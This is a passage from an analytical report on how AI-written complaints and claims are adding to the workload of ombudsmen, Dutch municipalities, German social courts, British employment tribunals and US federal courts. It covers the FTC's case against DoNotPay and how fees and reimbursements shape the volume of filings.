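These agents have an interest in the matter because the complaints are about them, and they gave no figures on how many complaints used AI or how many failed. A situation that an agent calls small may be serious to the tenant living with it. One of their criticisms is easier to check. Tsuman and Stokes have both seen complaints that rely on the Renters' Reform Bill, which the previous Conservative government proposed but never enacted. The law that tenants can now use is the Renters' Rights Act 2025. This is a likely mistake for a chatbot because the names are similar and the web contains years of articles about the abandoned bill.

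Tsuman wants The Property Ombudsman to require complainants to disclose any use of AI, while still letting their complaints proceed. Its ombudsman, Lesley Horton, has refused. She told *The Negotiator*, in *Consumers won't have to declare use of AI, rules Ombudsman*, that the scheme's codes govern agents, not consumers, and that legitimate complaints should not face unnecessary barriers. A declaration also wouldn't help establish the facts in dispute, such as whether a boiler was broken. Horton agrees that relevant evidence has become harder to find among "inaccurate, repetitive or unnecessary material", and that finding it takes more time and money. Her account is more persuasive than the agents' because she has to decide between the two sides.

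Published reports disagree about how fast complaints to The Property Ombudsman have grown recently. *The Negotiator* reports that complaints in the first half of 2026 were more than 50% higher than in the same period of 2025, but *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes* (Loc, 2026) gives the comparison year as 2024. The year matters because complaints against letting agents rose 47%, from 2,863 in 2024 to 4,220 in 2025, according to an analysis by the property software company Propoly, reported in *Letting agent complaints rise 47% amid regulatory pressure* (Loc, 2026). If all complaints to the scheme grew at that rate, a 50% rise since 2024 would mean that they had almost stopped growing in 2026, while a 50% rise since 2025 would mean that they had more than doubled in two years.

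The Property Ombudsman attributes the increase to AI, greater awareness of consumer rights and the Renters' Rights Act. Most of the Act's changes for private tenants took effect on 1 May 2026, so they applied for only two months of the period, though earlier publicity may have prompted complaints. Many disputes begin when an agent fails to send updates or explain a delay, and a chatbot can help an annoyed tenant turn that failure into a formal complaint.

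AI can also help tenants with legal work that is harder than writing a complaint. *Two residents in their 70s use AI to successfully appeal possession order*, published by Inside Housing, reports that two social housing tenants who could not afford lawyers used AI legal software to win an appeal against an order that would have let their housing association take back their home. This case shows that such software can help, but not how often it helps or misleads people. To find out, researchers would have to give a tool to some tenants and not others, then compare how many got repairs or won their complaints. Counting only successful letters would miss the tenants who relied on bad advice and gave up.

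### Australia and the European Union

The Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), Australia's equivalent of the Financial Ombudsman Service, received more than 30,000 complaints in the first quarter of 2026, about 5,600 (23%) more than a year earlier. Capital Brief's *AI slop is clogging up Australia's financial complaints system* quotes an AFCA spokesperson who said people were increasingly using AI to complain, sometimes with irrelevant material or legal arguments that do not apply in Australia. Such errors slow the process. In the quoted remarks, the spokesperson does not attribute the increase to AI, and 2025 had already been a record year.

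The European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about the EU's own institutions, has more direct evidence of how chatbots add to the caseload. The office handled 3,490 complaints in 2025, up 54%. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026), the office said the rise was partly due to AI tools suggesting it to people who wanted help with the EU administration. Tomlinson and Meers had asked whether AI tells people about a remedy or only does the writing for those who already knew of it, and here it apparently tells them about it.

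Many of those people seem to have complained to the wrong body. The European Ombudsman opened 492 inquiries in 2025, only 19% more than the year before. Calculated from the percentages, complaints rose by about 1,220 and inquiries by about 80, or roughly one extra inquiry for every 15 extra complaints. In 2024 the office had opened about one inquiry for every five or six complaints. Limited staff could also have held down the number of inquiries, but the office has set up an AI taskforce partly to reduce complaints outside its mandate. Such a complaint may still concern a real wrong by a national authority, which the European Ombudsman cannot investigate. A chatbot with accurate information about the office's remit could have directed the complainant to the right ombudsman at the start.

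## Companies that file on users' behalf, from DoNotPay to Dutch property tax objections

Companies that file for customers make money in different ways, which affects how many claims they look for and how carefully they prepare them. DoNotPay, an online service for American consumers, charged a subscription and promoted its AI heavily. Dutch firms that object to property valuations charged most homeowners nothing, and in 2023 they challenged the values of 305,000 homes.

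### What a firm earns from a claim

Many firms work on a "no win, no fee" basis and keep a share of whatever the customer is awarded. If *s* is that share, *p* the chance of success, *V* the value of the claim and *k* the firm's cost of preparing it, the firm gains from filing when

*s* × *p* × *V* > *k*

The filing rule was illustrated with an invented £200 claim that had a 40% chance of winning. A firm that keeps 30% of any payout can expect 0.3 × 0.4 × £200 = £24 from that claim. If a clerk's time costs £30 a claim, the firm turns the customer away. If software cuts the cost to £4, the firm can expect to make £20 a claim, or £1 million on 50,000 such claims. Most of them will lose, but the fees from those that win cover the cost of filing them all. The customer can expect £56 after the firm's share and only has to sign up.

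An institution can push *k* back up by charging firms for each case, as Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service now does.

A firm that charges a subscription earns the same whether or not a letter succeeds. Its income depends on how many people join and stay, so it has an incentive to advertise boldly and spend little on each filing. Dissatisfied customers can cancel, but someone whose demand letter goes unanswered may not know whether the problem was the letter or the claim.

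### From parking tickets to a "robot lawyer"

Joshua Browder, a British student at Stanford, launched DoNotPay in 2015 to help drivers appeal parking tickets. Drivers answered simple questions on the website, such as whether the parking signs were clearly visible. The site used the answers to work out whether they had grounds for an appeal, and then to fill in a template letter. This needed no language model, because a parking appeal has only a few recognised grounds and the facts fit into short answers.

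Browder said in 2016 that the tool had overturned 160,000 of 250,000 tickets in London and New York, or 64%. Even if the founder's own count was accurate, it does not show how much the letters helped, since drivers who write their own appeals also win some of them and the tool's questions filtered out people with no grounds to appeal. A fair test would have compared the tool's users with similar drivers who appealed alone.

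DoNotPay later moved into much harder work. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought a case against the company under consumer protection law, *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc*. The complaint describes a service that promised to fight companies and the government "across two hundred areas of the law". For $36 every two months, subscribers could ask for defamation letters, divorce settlements, restraining orders and small-claims lawsuits. A separate plan for small businesses cost $49.99 a month. The company called itself "the world's first robot lawyer" and said its customers could sue anyone at the press of a button.

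### The FTC's case

According to the complaint, the service asked for too few facts to do what it advertised. An assault victim who chose the "Sue Now" feature had to supply only a short phrase describing the incident. The chatbot then invited further questions or concerns, but gave the same irrelevant reply about account settings whatever the person typed. The service produced a half-page letter containing the phrase, a demand for money and a warning that a court case could be costly.

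The FTC also alleged that DoNotPay had never tested whether its legal features worked as well as a human lawyer. Employees had not checked the quality and accuracy of most of the documents and advice, and the company had not hired any lawyers to do so. The service used OpenAI's ChatGPT among other software, but none of its technology had been trained on a comprehensive and current body of American law. Some subscribers complained that the documents were unusable.

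Other allegations concerned DoNotPay's advertising. The company said it could check a small business's website for hundreds of legal violations using only the owner's email address, which the FTC said was false. Its website displayed a glowing quotation credited to the *Los Angeles Times* that came from a high-school student's opinion piece in a section of the newspaper's site for young contributors.

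The FTC's complaint gives strong evidence of a gap between DoNotPay's advertising and its product, but little evidence of how subscribers' disputes ended. It does not state how often the company's letters succeeded, and a half-page demand may be enough to make a trader refund $100, even if it would be useless in a defamation case. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations.

The FTC issued its final order in January 2025, and its commissioners approved it by 5 votes to 0 (FTC, 2025). DoNotPay must pay $193,000, about what 900 subscribers would pay in a year at the price in the complaint. The order also requires the company to notify people who subscribed between 2021 and 2023, keep records and report on its compliance. DoNotPay may not claim to perform like a lawyer or any other professional without reliable evidence, which the order defines as tests, studies or other evidence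 that qualified people have produced objectively, using methods the profession accepts.

The order restricts what DoNotPay says about its service but does not stop it from writing legal letters. In June 2023, after the State Bar of California accused it of practising law without authorisation, the company said it had removed every product on its website that generated legal documents. Its other features handled everyday tasks such as claiming rebates, changing addresses and deleting accounts. DoNotPay was still advertising its use of AI in 2026, when Schmitz and colleagues cited it as a successor to the claims companies that file from templates.

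### Objecting to a Dutch property valuation

Dutch municipalities estimate the market value of every home each year under a law known as WOZ. The average was €439,000 in 2026, according to DutchNews' *Official home values rise 10% as Utrecht overtakes Noord-Holland* (2026). The value affects the municipal property tax, part of income tax and a levy for the regional water board. An owner who thinks the value is too high can object to the municipality for free and, if that fails, go to court.

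When an objection succeeded because the municipality had made a mistake, the municipality had to pay a standard amount towards the owner's professional help. The Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022), the junior finance minister, told parliament that the firms filing objections for owners mostly worked free of charge and earned their income from these reimbursements. *Kostenvergoeding volgens Bpb en de woz-beschikking* (2021), a study by COELO, a research centre for local government finance, had already found that such firms were filing a growing share of objections.

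The standard payment did not depend on how much tax the owner saved. If *F* is the payment, the firm gained whenever

*p* × *F* > *k*

so the value of the claim, *V*, no longer mattered. Suppose a successful objection lowers a home's value by €11,000 and the property tax rate is 0.1%. The owner saves €11 a year on that tax, which is hardly worth an evening's work. A firm that collects €600 from the municipality has every reason to file.

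The firms also had reason to recruit widely. *No cure no pay in WOZ en BPM serieus probleem* (2021) reports that in 2018 the Waarderingskamer, the national supervisor of property valuations, warned the government that the firms were mainly pursuing the highest possible reimbursement and putting their clients' interests second. One firm had sponsored a sports club and paid it more as it brought in more customers.

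Objections more than doubled in 2023, both from firms and from everyone else. AI is an unlikely explanation, because ChatGPT was only a few months old and home values had just risen by an average of 17%. Firms filed 44% of the objections about homes that year, up from about 33% in 2020, according to the Waarderingskamer's *Landelijk onderzoek afhandeling (no-cure-no-pay-)bezwaren WOZ 2024* (2024), which covers 250 of the country's 342 municipalities.

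Municipalities upheld 21.3% of the firms' objections about homes and 41.8% of the others, most of which came from owners acting for themselves. This gap fits the firms' incentives, because filing in bulk at low cost lets them include weak cases, whereas owners who write their own objections have usually noticed something wrong. Owners may also have reported the obvious errors themselves, leaving the firms with harder cases. The firms still won 52,589 objections in those municipalities, many of which would probably never have been made without them.

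### The payment reform

A law that took effect in January 2024 reduced the reimbursement in disputes over property values, car registration tax and traffic fines. For property disputes, it multiplies the standard amount by 0.25 or, in some cases, 0.10. With a payment of €600 and the firms' 21% success rate, an objection used to bring in an average of €126. The new multipliers reduce that to about €32 or €13. A firm that spends €50 on each objection would have made a profit before the law but would now lose money at either rate.

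Firms challenged the cuts in court. *Het was een fijn gesprek, maar uw bezwaar is helaas te laat* (2025) reports that hopes for the law fell in July 2024, when the Supreme Court ruled against a separate rule setting a lower rate for the objection stage. But on 17 January 2025 the same court upheld the new multipliers, finding that they did not discriminate or breach EU law or international treaties (Waarderingskamer, *Aandachtspunten afhandeling bezwaar- en beroepsprocedures*, 2025).

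The lower reimbursement applies only to no-win-no-fee work. In a case discussed in *FED 2025/109* (2025), the client had agreed to a fixed entry fee of €750. The Supreme Court held that this ruled out a no-win-no-fee arrangement, so the higher reimbursement was due. Few people with an ordinary home would risk €750 to save a small amount of tax, so this exception is unlikely to revive mass filing.

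The Waarderingskamer's *Staat van de WOZ 2026* (2026) gives the number of homes under objection each year. The counts below for 2023 to 2025 date from April, and the 2026 count from about the same time of year. The last column is the total minus the firms' objections.

| Year | Average rise in home values | Objections by no-win-no-fee firms | All other objections |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 17.0% | 265,000 | 330,000 |
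| 2024 | 2.8% | 169,000 | 156,000 |
| 2025 | 5.4% | 152,000 | 133,000 |
| 2026 | 10.6% | 36,000 | 184,000 |

Objections filed by the firms fell by 36% in 2024, but other objections, which the reform did not affect, fell by 53%. Home values had barely risen, so owners had less to object to. The Waarderingskamer's *Staat van de WOZ 2025* (2025) likewise attributed part of the following year's fall to slower growth in house prices. Even so, many people credited the reform with the 2024 fall. Gemeente.nu (2024), a news site for municipalities, wrote that the new rules seemed to be working, and quoted Andries Kok of the association of Dutch municipalities as saying that some firms had already withdrawn.

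The figures for 2026 are much better evidence. The firms' objections fell by 76%, and their advertisements almost disappeared in the first months of the year, even though values rose almost twice as fast as the year before and the supervisor had expected more objections. The firms' objections had fallen by only 10% in 2025, although the Supreme Court upheld the cuts that January, just before the round of objections began. Firms may have needed another year to wind down, but the figures do not show why the sharp fall came in 2026. Municipalities' payments for successful cases had already dropped from €41 million in 2023 to €14.5 million in 2025.

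Owners could have lost a useful service, but the Waarderingskamer thinks they remain well protected because most municipalities are easy to reach and many correct mistakes without a formal objection. It also says it saw no sign in the press or on social media of people struggling to object. This absence of complaints is weak evidence, since people who never learn that their valuation is wrong won't complain about it. A more informative test would be to check the valuations of a sample of homes whose owners used to rely on a firm and no longer object.

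### Residents with a chatbot

The reform cannot deter owners who write objections with a free chatbot, because the reimbursement pays for professional help, which they don't use. Objections from outside the no-win-no-fee firms rose by about 51,000, or 38%, in 2026. Chatbots may have contributed, but rising property values seem a simpler explanation, because the table shows that these objections were most numerous in 2023, when values rose fastest. Some former customers of the firms presumably also filed for themselves. The Waarderingskamer's report discusses AI as a tool for municipalities but does not mention residents using it.

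Schmitz and colleagues list Dutch property valuation objections as a case of flooding in both number and complexity. The national totals do not support the claim about number after 2023, since the number of homes under objection fell from 595,000 to 220,000 in three years. The objections may still have become longer, but the totals do not measure length.

Municipalities have more to say about AI in objections to housing plans. BNR, a radio station, and Cobouw, a construction trade journal, questioned 35 municipalities, developers, trade associations and lawyers. Twenty saw signs that people were using AI to object, mostly in the past year and a half, but none could say how often, according to Gemeente.nu's *Miljarden voor meer, sneller en beter bouwen maar toename AI-bezwaarschriften vertraagt woningbouwprojecten* (2026). Fahid Minhas, director of the developers' association NEPROM, said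 objectors could now easily add claims about nitrogen permits, parking standards and noise. The municipality then has to do new research to rebut each one, he said in Dagblad010's *AI-gegenereerde bezwaarschriften vertragen de woningbouw* (2026). Developers have an interest in fewer objections, but his account is credible because a building plan must satisfy many separate rules. A chatbot has less to add to an objection to a home valuation, which depends mainly on sale prices and the features of the house.

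People may also trust such letters too readily. In *Bezwaar maken met AI*, researchers at HAN, a Dutch university of applied sciences, gave ten people a fictitious decision to stop and reclaim their welfare benefits, and asked them to write an objection with ChatGPT. On average, the participants rated their trust in the finished letter at 8.0 out of 10 and their trust in AI generally at 6.4. One said they would print the letter and post it unchanged. Ten people are too few to generalise from, but people probably find it harder to doubt a fluent letter about their own case than AI in general.

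A payment rule helped create mass filing of Dutch property tax objections without language models, and a change to that rule largely ended it while chatbots were spreading. To reduce objections from individuals, municipalities have to deal with the reasons people object. Gemeente Aalten's *WOZ value too high?* invites residents to phone or visit, and promises to correct mistakes free of charge. A regulation revised in 2026 also requires municipalities to check a home's recorded features with its owner periodically, before they set the value. This could prevent many disputes, because more than half of the firms' successful objections about homes in 2023 were decided on secondary features, which include the building's condition.

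### Who answers for a wrong filing

The person named on a filing usually bears the immediate consequences. If a chatbot invents a comparable sale, the municipality rejects the objection and the owner keeps the higher tax bill. The same principle applied to evidence in a Dutch commercial case. VATupdate's *Judge dismisses ChatGPT analysis as evidence of breach of contract* (2026) reports that the company UMS refused to pay for a business plan, citing a ChatGPT analysis as evidence that the plan was deficient. UMS's lawyer had not supplied the prompt or explained the settings, and admitted that the analysis was based on an incomplete draft. The judge disregarded it and ordered UMS to pay in full.

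The institution also incurs costs that it may not recover. TNO describes a case in which a Dutch municipality and a court spent a great deal of time refuting arguments based on nonexistent sources, which ChatGPT had probably made up.

A firm that files for customers can be answerable to regulators as well as to those customers. The FTC acted against DoNotPay over its advertising, and the California Bar objected to it practising law at all. Neither action decided what the company owed a subscriber whose letter was wrong. The FTC's order allows the agency to use the $193,000 for refunds, but refunding a subscription would not compensate someone who lost a claim because of a bad letter. That person would have to bring a separate claim against the company and show that a better letter would have won.

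The FTC did not extend its order to the developer of the underlying model. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, had asked it to make DoNotPay audit its service and obtain similar audits and independent evaluations from that developer. Another group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, asked for clear warnings that the legal advice might be inaccurate. In its replies, published under the FTC's *In the Matter of DoNotPay, Inc* (2025), the agency declined both requests, saying its ban on unsupported claims was enough. The replies concern only the terms of this settlement, not whether a developer could be liable to someone harmed by a filing. That question matters more for people who use a chatbot directly, because they have no filing company to hold responsible.

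## Courts and tribunals that charge nothing to file, in Germany and Britain

Germany's social courts and Britain's employment tribunals charge claimants no fee, and judges in both say AI is adding to their work. The Dutch government could reduce mass filing by cutting what firms earned from it, but that would not help these courts with people who write their own claims in the hope of getting a benefit or unpaid wages. German ministers are now considering a fee. Britain charged one from 2013 to 2017.

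### What a German social court does

Germany's social courts decide disputes about statutory benefits. For example, a job centre may refuse to cover someone's rent, a pension insurer may deny that a person is too ill to work, or a health insurer may refuse to pay for a wheelchair. Sozialgericht Duisburg's annual report, *Pressebericht 2025* (2026), also lists disputes about care insurance, disability status, parental allowance and support for asylum seekers. The court serves about 2.3 million people in and around the western Ruhr.

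Claimants pay no court fee, while the authority they sue pays a flat €150. They don't need a lawyer and seldom have to pay the other side's costs. Many have no income except the payment in dispute, so even a small fee might stop them from challenging a refusal.

A social court judge must also establish the facts, for example by questioning the claimant's doctors or ordering a medical report, even if the claimant never thought of it. This rule protects people who can manage only a short, clumsy claim. In an ordinary civil case, the parties choose what to put before the court, and a claimant who leaves out a decisive fact may lose.

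A long submission takes a court a lot of time because the judge has to read all of it. Suppose a man whose benefit has been cut sends 300 pages of legal argument, and page 212 mentions an illness that kept him from an appointment at the job centre. The illness could decide the case, and a judge who stopped at page 20 would miss it. NRV (2026), an association of German judges, points out that courts must examine AI-written arguments carefully too, even when they are irrelevant or false.

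An ordinary suit in Duisburg takes 13.65 months on average. People who cannot wait can apply for an urgent order, which takes 1.65 months. Judges deal with these applications first. Applicants must show why their claim is urgent, but they need to show only that it is probably justified.

### The rise in urgent applications

Schmitz and colleagues report that some German social courts attribute most of a 55% rise in their caseload in 2025 to AI-written claims. Courts and states have published much smaller increases in total new cases for that year: 13.4% in Duisburg, 8.2% in Saxony (Medienservice Sachsen, *Steigende Verfahrenszahlen an den Gerichten der Sächsischen Sozialgerichtsbarkeit*) and almost 20% in Hesse (Sozialgerichtsbarkeit Hessen, 2026). The 55% probably refers to urgent applications, which rose by about that much in several places.

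| Courts and period | Ordinary suits | Urgent applications |
|---|---|---|
| Duisburg, 2025 | +10.2% | +53.2% |
| Germany, 2025 | +10% | +47% |
| Germany, cases against job centres, January–July 2026 | +19% | +125% |

Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026) reports the national figures for 2025, which come from a survey by a judges' journal. Urgent cases in Baden-Württemberg rose by almost 60%, according to Stuttgarter Zeitung's *Justiz in BW* (2026).

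The rise in ordinary suits followed a long decline. Justiz NRW's *Geschäftsentwicklung der Klagen vor den Sozialgerichten* (2026) shows that the social courts of North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, received 89,384 suits in 2018, 60,671 in 2024 and 66,308 in 2025. The 2025 figure was still lower than that for 2021. Urgent applications, by contrast, were at their highest in at least five years in Duisburg, which received 1,080 in 2025.

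### Why judges suspect AI

The Duisburg court bases its view on the timing of the increase, which began in the second half of 2025, and on the strikingly large number of applicants without a lawyer. It also cites the submissions, many of which were very long. Judges regularly found confident arguments in them that relied on invented law or judgments. The court thinks people use chatbots to overcome a language barrier or because they cannot find a specialist lawyer. Germany has about 1,600 specialist lawyers in social law and 11,300 in employment law, according to figures quoted in a parliamentary question. A lawyer who advises a poor client under the state's advice scheme receives €42.

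Judges in Hanover, Kiel, Dresden, Leipzig and Schleswig told a newspaper group that they too were seeing more AI-written submissions, but the courts do not count them. Sozialgericht Gelsenkirchen's *Pressemappe 2026* (2026) explains that people rarely label such texts, so judges estimate from experience. They believe AI helped write a considerable share of submissions about basic income support, especially those from people without lawyers, but their estimates differ in other fields. When members of parliament asked for figures on AI-written filings across the courts, the federal government replied in *Einsatz, Chancen und Risiken künstlicher Intelligenz in der Justiz* (2026) that it had no reliable numbers showing a recent increase.

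A made-up judgment is good evidence that somebody used a chatbot, as it is in American lawsuits filed by people without lawyers, but it does not show that the person filed only because of the chatbot. The Duisburg figures for basic income support are more useful on that question. Ordinary suits in this field rose by only 1% in 2025, from 2,530 to 2,555, while urgent applications rose by 45%, from 503 to 728. If job centres had just made many more disputed decisions, ordinary suits should also have risen by more than 1%. A chatbot that suggests an urgent application to everyone who is short of money would produce this pattern, but so would a group of claimants who have used up their savings and can no longer wait a year for a judgment.

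### Poverty and changes in the rules

*Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) presents the case that hardship is behind the rise in cases against German job centres. It summarises a study of the first seven months of 2026. Compared with the same period of 2025, formal objections filed with the job centres rose by 31%, lawsuits by about 19% and urgent court applications by 125%. Urgent applications increased in all 16 states and more than doubled in 12. One explanation suggested in the study is growing financial pressure on people with low incomes. Helena Steinhaus of Sanktionsfrei, a group that supports claimants, says job centres have become much harsher and that her group now routinely makes payments to keep people from losing their homes.

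These organisations campaign for claimants, and the courts have their own interest in more staff and shorter files. Hesse's courts, which have less reason to take the claimants' side, also point to the strained economy and the cost of living. n-tv's *KI macht Sozialgerichten zu schaffen* (2026) reports that AI is one of several reasons given for the rise in Bavaria.

The Duisburg court attributes some of the increase there to a change in how the regional authority approves assistants for disabled children in nurseries. Urgent applications about social assistance, the benefit of last resort, doubled in 2025. Many social assistance disputes concerned these assistants, and most of those were urgent cases. A parent who sued because of the change may have used a chatbot to write the application, but the authority's decision prompted it.

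Urgent applications more than doubled across most of Germany within a year, while suits rose by a fifth. AI probably accounts for a substantial part of that difference, since neither hardship nor a local rule explains it very well. Courts could test this by publishing separate figures for applicants with and without lawyers. If hardship were the main cause, applications filed by lawyers should have risen steeply too, at least until the few specialists could take no more cases.

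### Fewer judges and uncertain results

Duisburg's backlog grew by 4.4% in 2025, to 11,305 cases. New cases rose by 13.4%, but new cases per judge rose by 21%, because the court's judicial staff fell from the equivalent of 31.3 full-time posts to 29.4. Each judge completed about 353 cases, only 2% fewer than in 2024. At that pace, the 2024 number of judges would have completed about 11,040 cases, more than the 10,850 the court received, and the backlog would have shrunk slightly.

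The urgent cases may still have displaced other work. Duisburg's judges issued 387 orders in urgent cases, up from 246, and 574 judgments in ordinary suits, down from 636. A woman waiting for a ruling on her disability pension may have to wait longer because someone else filed a hopeless urgent application. On average, though, ordinary suits took about a month less than in 2024.

Christine Fuchsloch, president of the Federal Social Court, has warned that the growth in urgent cases could block the justice system. In an interview in *Künstliche Intelligenz vor Gericht* (Rath, 2026), she spoke of AI-written submissions "that lead to nothing". The available results neither confirm nor refute this, because the courts do not record which submissions AI wrote.

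Claimants do not seem to be winning more often. They had at least partial success in 21.2% of the Saxon suits that judges decided in 2025, compared with 23.4% in 2024, according to Medienservice Sachsen. That change is small compared with earlier swings in urgent cases, where the success rate rose from 27% in 2021 to 37% in 2022 and then fell back to 26%, all before the surge, according to an earlier report by the same service.

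Most suits end without a decision. Saxon claimants withdrew 5,643 suits in 2025, while authorities conceded 1,403 and settled 576. Many of the withdrawn suits were presumably weak, but some claimants may have given up a good case because they were tired of it.

Many claims have merit. Sell reports that about a third of the suits against job centres that ended in 2025 led to at least a partial correction. The courts of North Rhine-Westphalia report a figure of 19.5% in this field, and Duisburg 17.2%, perhaps because they count differently. Even at the lowest rate, more than one claimant in six had been denied something the law allowed.

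### Employment tribunals in Britain

Employment tribunals decide disputes between workers and employers over matters such as unfair dismissal, discrimination and unpaid wages. Filing is free, and a worker who loses rarely has to pay the employer's costs. According to Scottish Legal News' *AI submissions blamed for 39 per cent rise in Employment Tribunal claims*, claims rose by 39% in a year. Open claims brought by individuals, rather than by groups of workers, rose by 55% to 64,000 in the year to March 2026.

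Barry Clarke and Susan Walker, the presidents of the employment tribunals in England and Wales and in Scotland, said in the minutes of a meeting that AI was "likely behind" more complex claims, more requests to reconsider decisions and inflated calculations of what the employer owed. They also blamed it for an increase in applications for interim relief. In these remarks they did not attribute the 39% rise in claims to AI.

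Interim relief is an order that can make an employer take a dismissed worker back, or go on paying wages, until the tribunal decides the case. It is available only for a few kinds of dismissal, including some whistleblowing cases, and the worker normally has seven days to apply. Tribunals used to receive about 20 applications a year in total. Most tribunal offices now receive about 20 a month, and the total has risen more than a hundredfold.

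This is the most convincing evidence of AI's influence in either country. The increase cannot be due to employers dismissing a hundred times as many whistleblowers. Applying has been free since 2017, so people probably stayed away because the remedy was obscure and the deadline short. A worker can now learn about it from a chatbot on the evening of the dismissal. As at the European Ombudsman, people seem to be learning from AI about a remedy they had not heard of. The increase does not show whether the applications are any good, since a worker must show that the claim is likely to succeed.

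The evidence about ordinary claims is weaker, and there are other possible causes:

- **New employment rights.** Jessica Bass, a lawyer at Oury Clark, expects the government's reforms to add to the pressure on tribunals. But she was still describing them as upcoming in August 2026, so they can explain little of a rise in the year to March, except perhaps through publicity.
- **Layoffs.** British unemployment rose from about 4.4% at the end of 2024 to a little over 5% a year later. More people losing their jobs means more disputes about dismissal, but an increase of this size would not by itself produce 39% more claims.
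- **Slow hearings.** Danielle Parsons of the law firm Irwin Mitchell says the tribunals have been short of money for years and that some claims may not be heard until 2030 or later. Delay makes the backlog larger, and the tribunals were also completing cases at a slower rate. It does not obviously make more people file, and may discourage some.

AI therefore remains a plausible cause of part of the 39%, but nobody has measured how much. Its effect on the length of claims is easier to see. Bass describes claims of hundreds of pages that include every possible allegation, however weak. Parsons doubts that AI is the main cause of the delays, and says it can help workers who cannot afford a lawyer. Both lawyers may be right, because a chatbot can show a worker that she has a good claim for unpaid holiday and also add several weak claims.

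### The fees of 2013

British workers had been able to bring a claim for free since the 1960s. In July 2013 the coalition government introduced fees, partly to make users pay towards the cost of the tribunals and partly to discourage weak claims. Taking a claim to a hearing cost a worker £390 in total for a simple case, such as unpaid wages, and £1,200 for unfair dismissal or discrimination. People with low incomes could apply for a reduction, but most people with £3,000 in savings had to pay in full.

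Claims by individual workers fell from about 55,000 in 2012–13 to about 17,000 in 2016–17. The union UNISON challenged the tribunal fees and lost in the lower courts, but in July 2017 the Supreme Court unanimously ruled in its favour in *R (UNISON) v Lord Chancellor*. The fees ended at once and the government had to repay them.

The government's own review, which the Supreme Court discussed, found that the share of successful claims was consistently lower after the fees began and the share of unsuccessful ones consistently higher. If the fees had mainly kept out bad claims, workers should have won a larger share of those that remained, so the figures gave no sign that the fees had selected the better claims. The success rate may have fallen partly because, from 2014, workers also had to contact Acas, the state conciliation service, before they could file, which may have settled some of the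 stronger disputes early.

The filing rule helps to explain this. A worker who won could usually recover the fee from the employer. If *p* is the chance of winning, *V* the money at stake and *F* the fee, and if the worker has no other costs, it was worth filing when

*p* × *V* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

A claim for £300 of unpaid wages, with a fee of £390, was worth filing only if the chance of winning, *p*, was above 57%. For an unfair dismissal claim worth £10,000, with a fee of £1,200, about 11% was enough. The fees therefore deterred workers with an even chance of recovering a few days' pay, but not those with a poor chance of a large award. Claims for small sums did fall more sharply than others.

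The Supreme Court's main reason was that access to the courts is part of the rule of law, so a minister may not set fees that create a real risk of preventing people from using them. Lord Reed wrote that the fall in claims had been "so sharp, so substantial, and so sustained" that many people must have found the fees unaffordable. The court treated a fee as unaffordable if a family could pay it only by going without ordinary things for a month or two. Even an affordable fee could deny access if it made a claim for a small sum pointless.

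He added that access to a tribunal benefits people who never use it. An employer is more likely to pay the minimum wage if an unpaid worker can realistically sue. In Shavell's account, plaintiffs overlook this wider benefit.

By 2018–19 individual claims had recovered to more than 30,000 a year, still well below the level before the fees. Conciliation probably accounts for some of the difference. Workers responded strongly to the cost of filing, which makes it more plausible that free drafting help would also bring in more claims. The Conservative government proposed a much smaller fee of £55 in January 2024 but lost office before introducing it, and filing was still free in August 2026.

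Tribunals can also discourage weak arguments by requiring a deposit. A judge who thinks an allegation has little chance of success can order the worker to pay up to £1,000 before pursuing it. Unlike the fees of 2013, a deposit depends on the allegation's merit, and the judge must consider what the worker can afford. Deposits do not save judges much reading, though, because a judge has to find the weak allegation first.

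### A German fee

Saxony and Hesse proposed a fee for social court cases in November 2026, and a welfare association objected (Deutschlandfunk, *Justizministerkonferenz*, 2026). Saxony's justice minister, Constanze Geiert, had complained of submissions of up to 300 pages (Die Sachsen News, *Bericht*, 2026). At a conference in Hamburg, the justice ministers of the German states then called for measures against AI-written urgent applications, possibly including what taz calls a "protective fee". The ministers' decisions have no legal force, but the federal ministry often follows them (Schebitz, *Justizministerkonferenz 2026*, 2026). The federal justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, had already said in August that she wanted to reform court procedure because of AI (*Hubig will Prozessrecht wegen KI-Klagenflut reformieren*, 2026).

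A fee on all claims would have the same defect as the British one, and German claimants are often poorer. A single adult on basic income support receives €563 a month for living costs, so a €50 fee would take 9% of it. The German constitution guarantees that anyone whose rights a public authority has violated can go to court, and claimants' groups would use that guarantee to challenge the fee. The court could waive the fee for people on benefits, but then most people suspected of using AI would not pay it.

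A fee only for AI-written applications would work only if courts could recognise them. Gelsenkirchen's judges rely on experience to identify them, which may be good enough for an annual report but would be a poor basis for charging a fee. A claimant who writes stiff, formal German because it is her second language could be charged even though she never used a chatbot.

Judges have suggested making short applications easier instead. Jens Blüggel, president of North Rhine-Westphalia's higher social court, asks people to put their request simply and wants more dialogue with them, according to n-tv's *Sags doch einfach!* (2026). A short conversation could establish that a claimant is disputing €80 of heating costs, while finding this in a long document might take an hour. But VdK (2026), a large association representing benefit claimants and pensioners, observes a clear trend towards courts deciding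 cases on paper without a hearing.

The NRV wants an online service that helps people file, modelled on pilot projects in the civil courts. If claimants used a form to state which decision they dispute and what they need now, the judge would have the relevant facts at the start. The form would probably shorten many submissions, but it might also increase their number, and the judge would still have to read any attachments.

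Courts can already act against extreme abuse. In November 2026 the Berlin Administrative Court, which is not a social court, stopped the submissions of a man who had sent more than 180,000 pages through the justice system's secure online mailbox, according to beck-aktuell's *Mein Justizpostfach* (2026). At 800 pages a day, the volume alone was enough to show abuse. The power to stop abusive submissions does not help a judge with 40 claimants who have each sent 30 pages in good faith.

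## Lawsuits without lawyers in US federal courts

US federal courts charge a filing fee and, unlike Germany's social courts, expect claimants to supply the facts of their own case. Even so, people without lawyers brought almost twice as many federal civil cases in 2025 as in an average year before ChatGPT. American courts call these people "pro se" litigants.

### What a complaint has to contain

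A federal lawsuit begins with a document called a complaint. It must explain why a federal court can hear the case, identify the law the defendant allegedly broke and set out the facts. Federal courts mainly hear disputes under federal law and disputes over more than $75,000 between people from different states.

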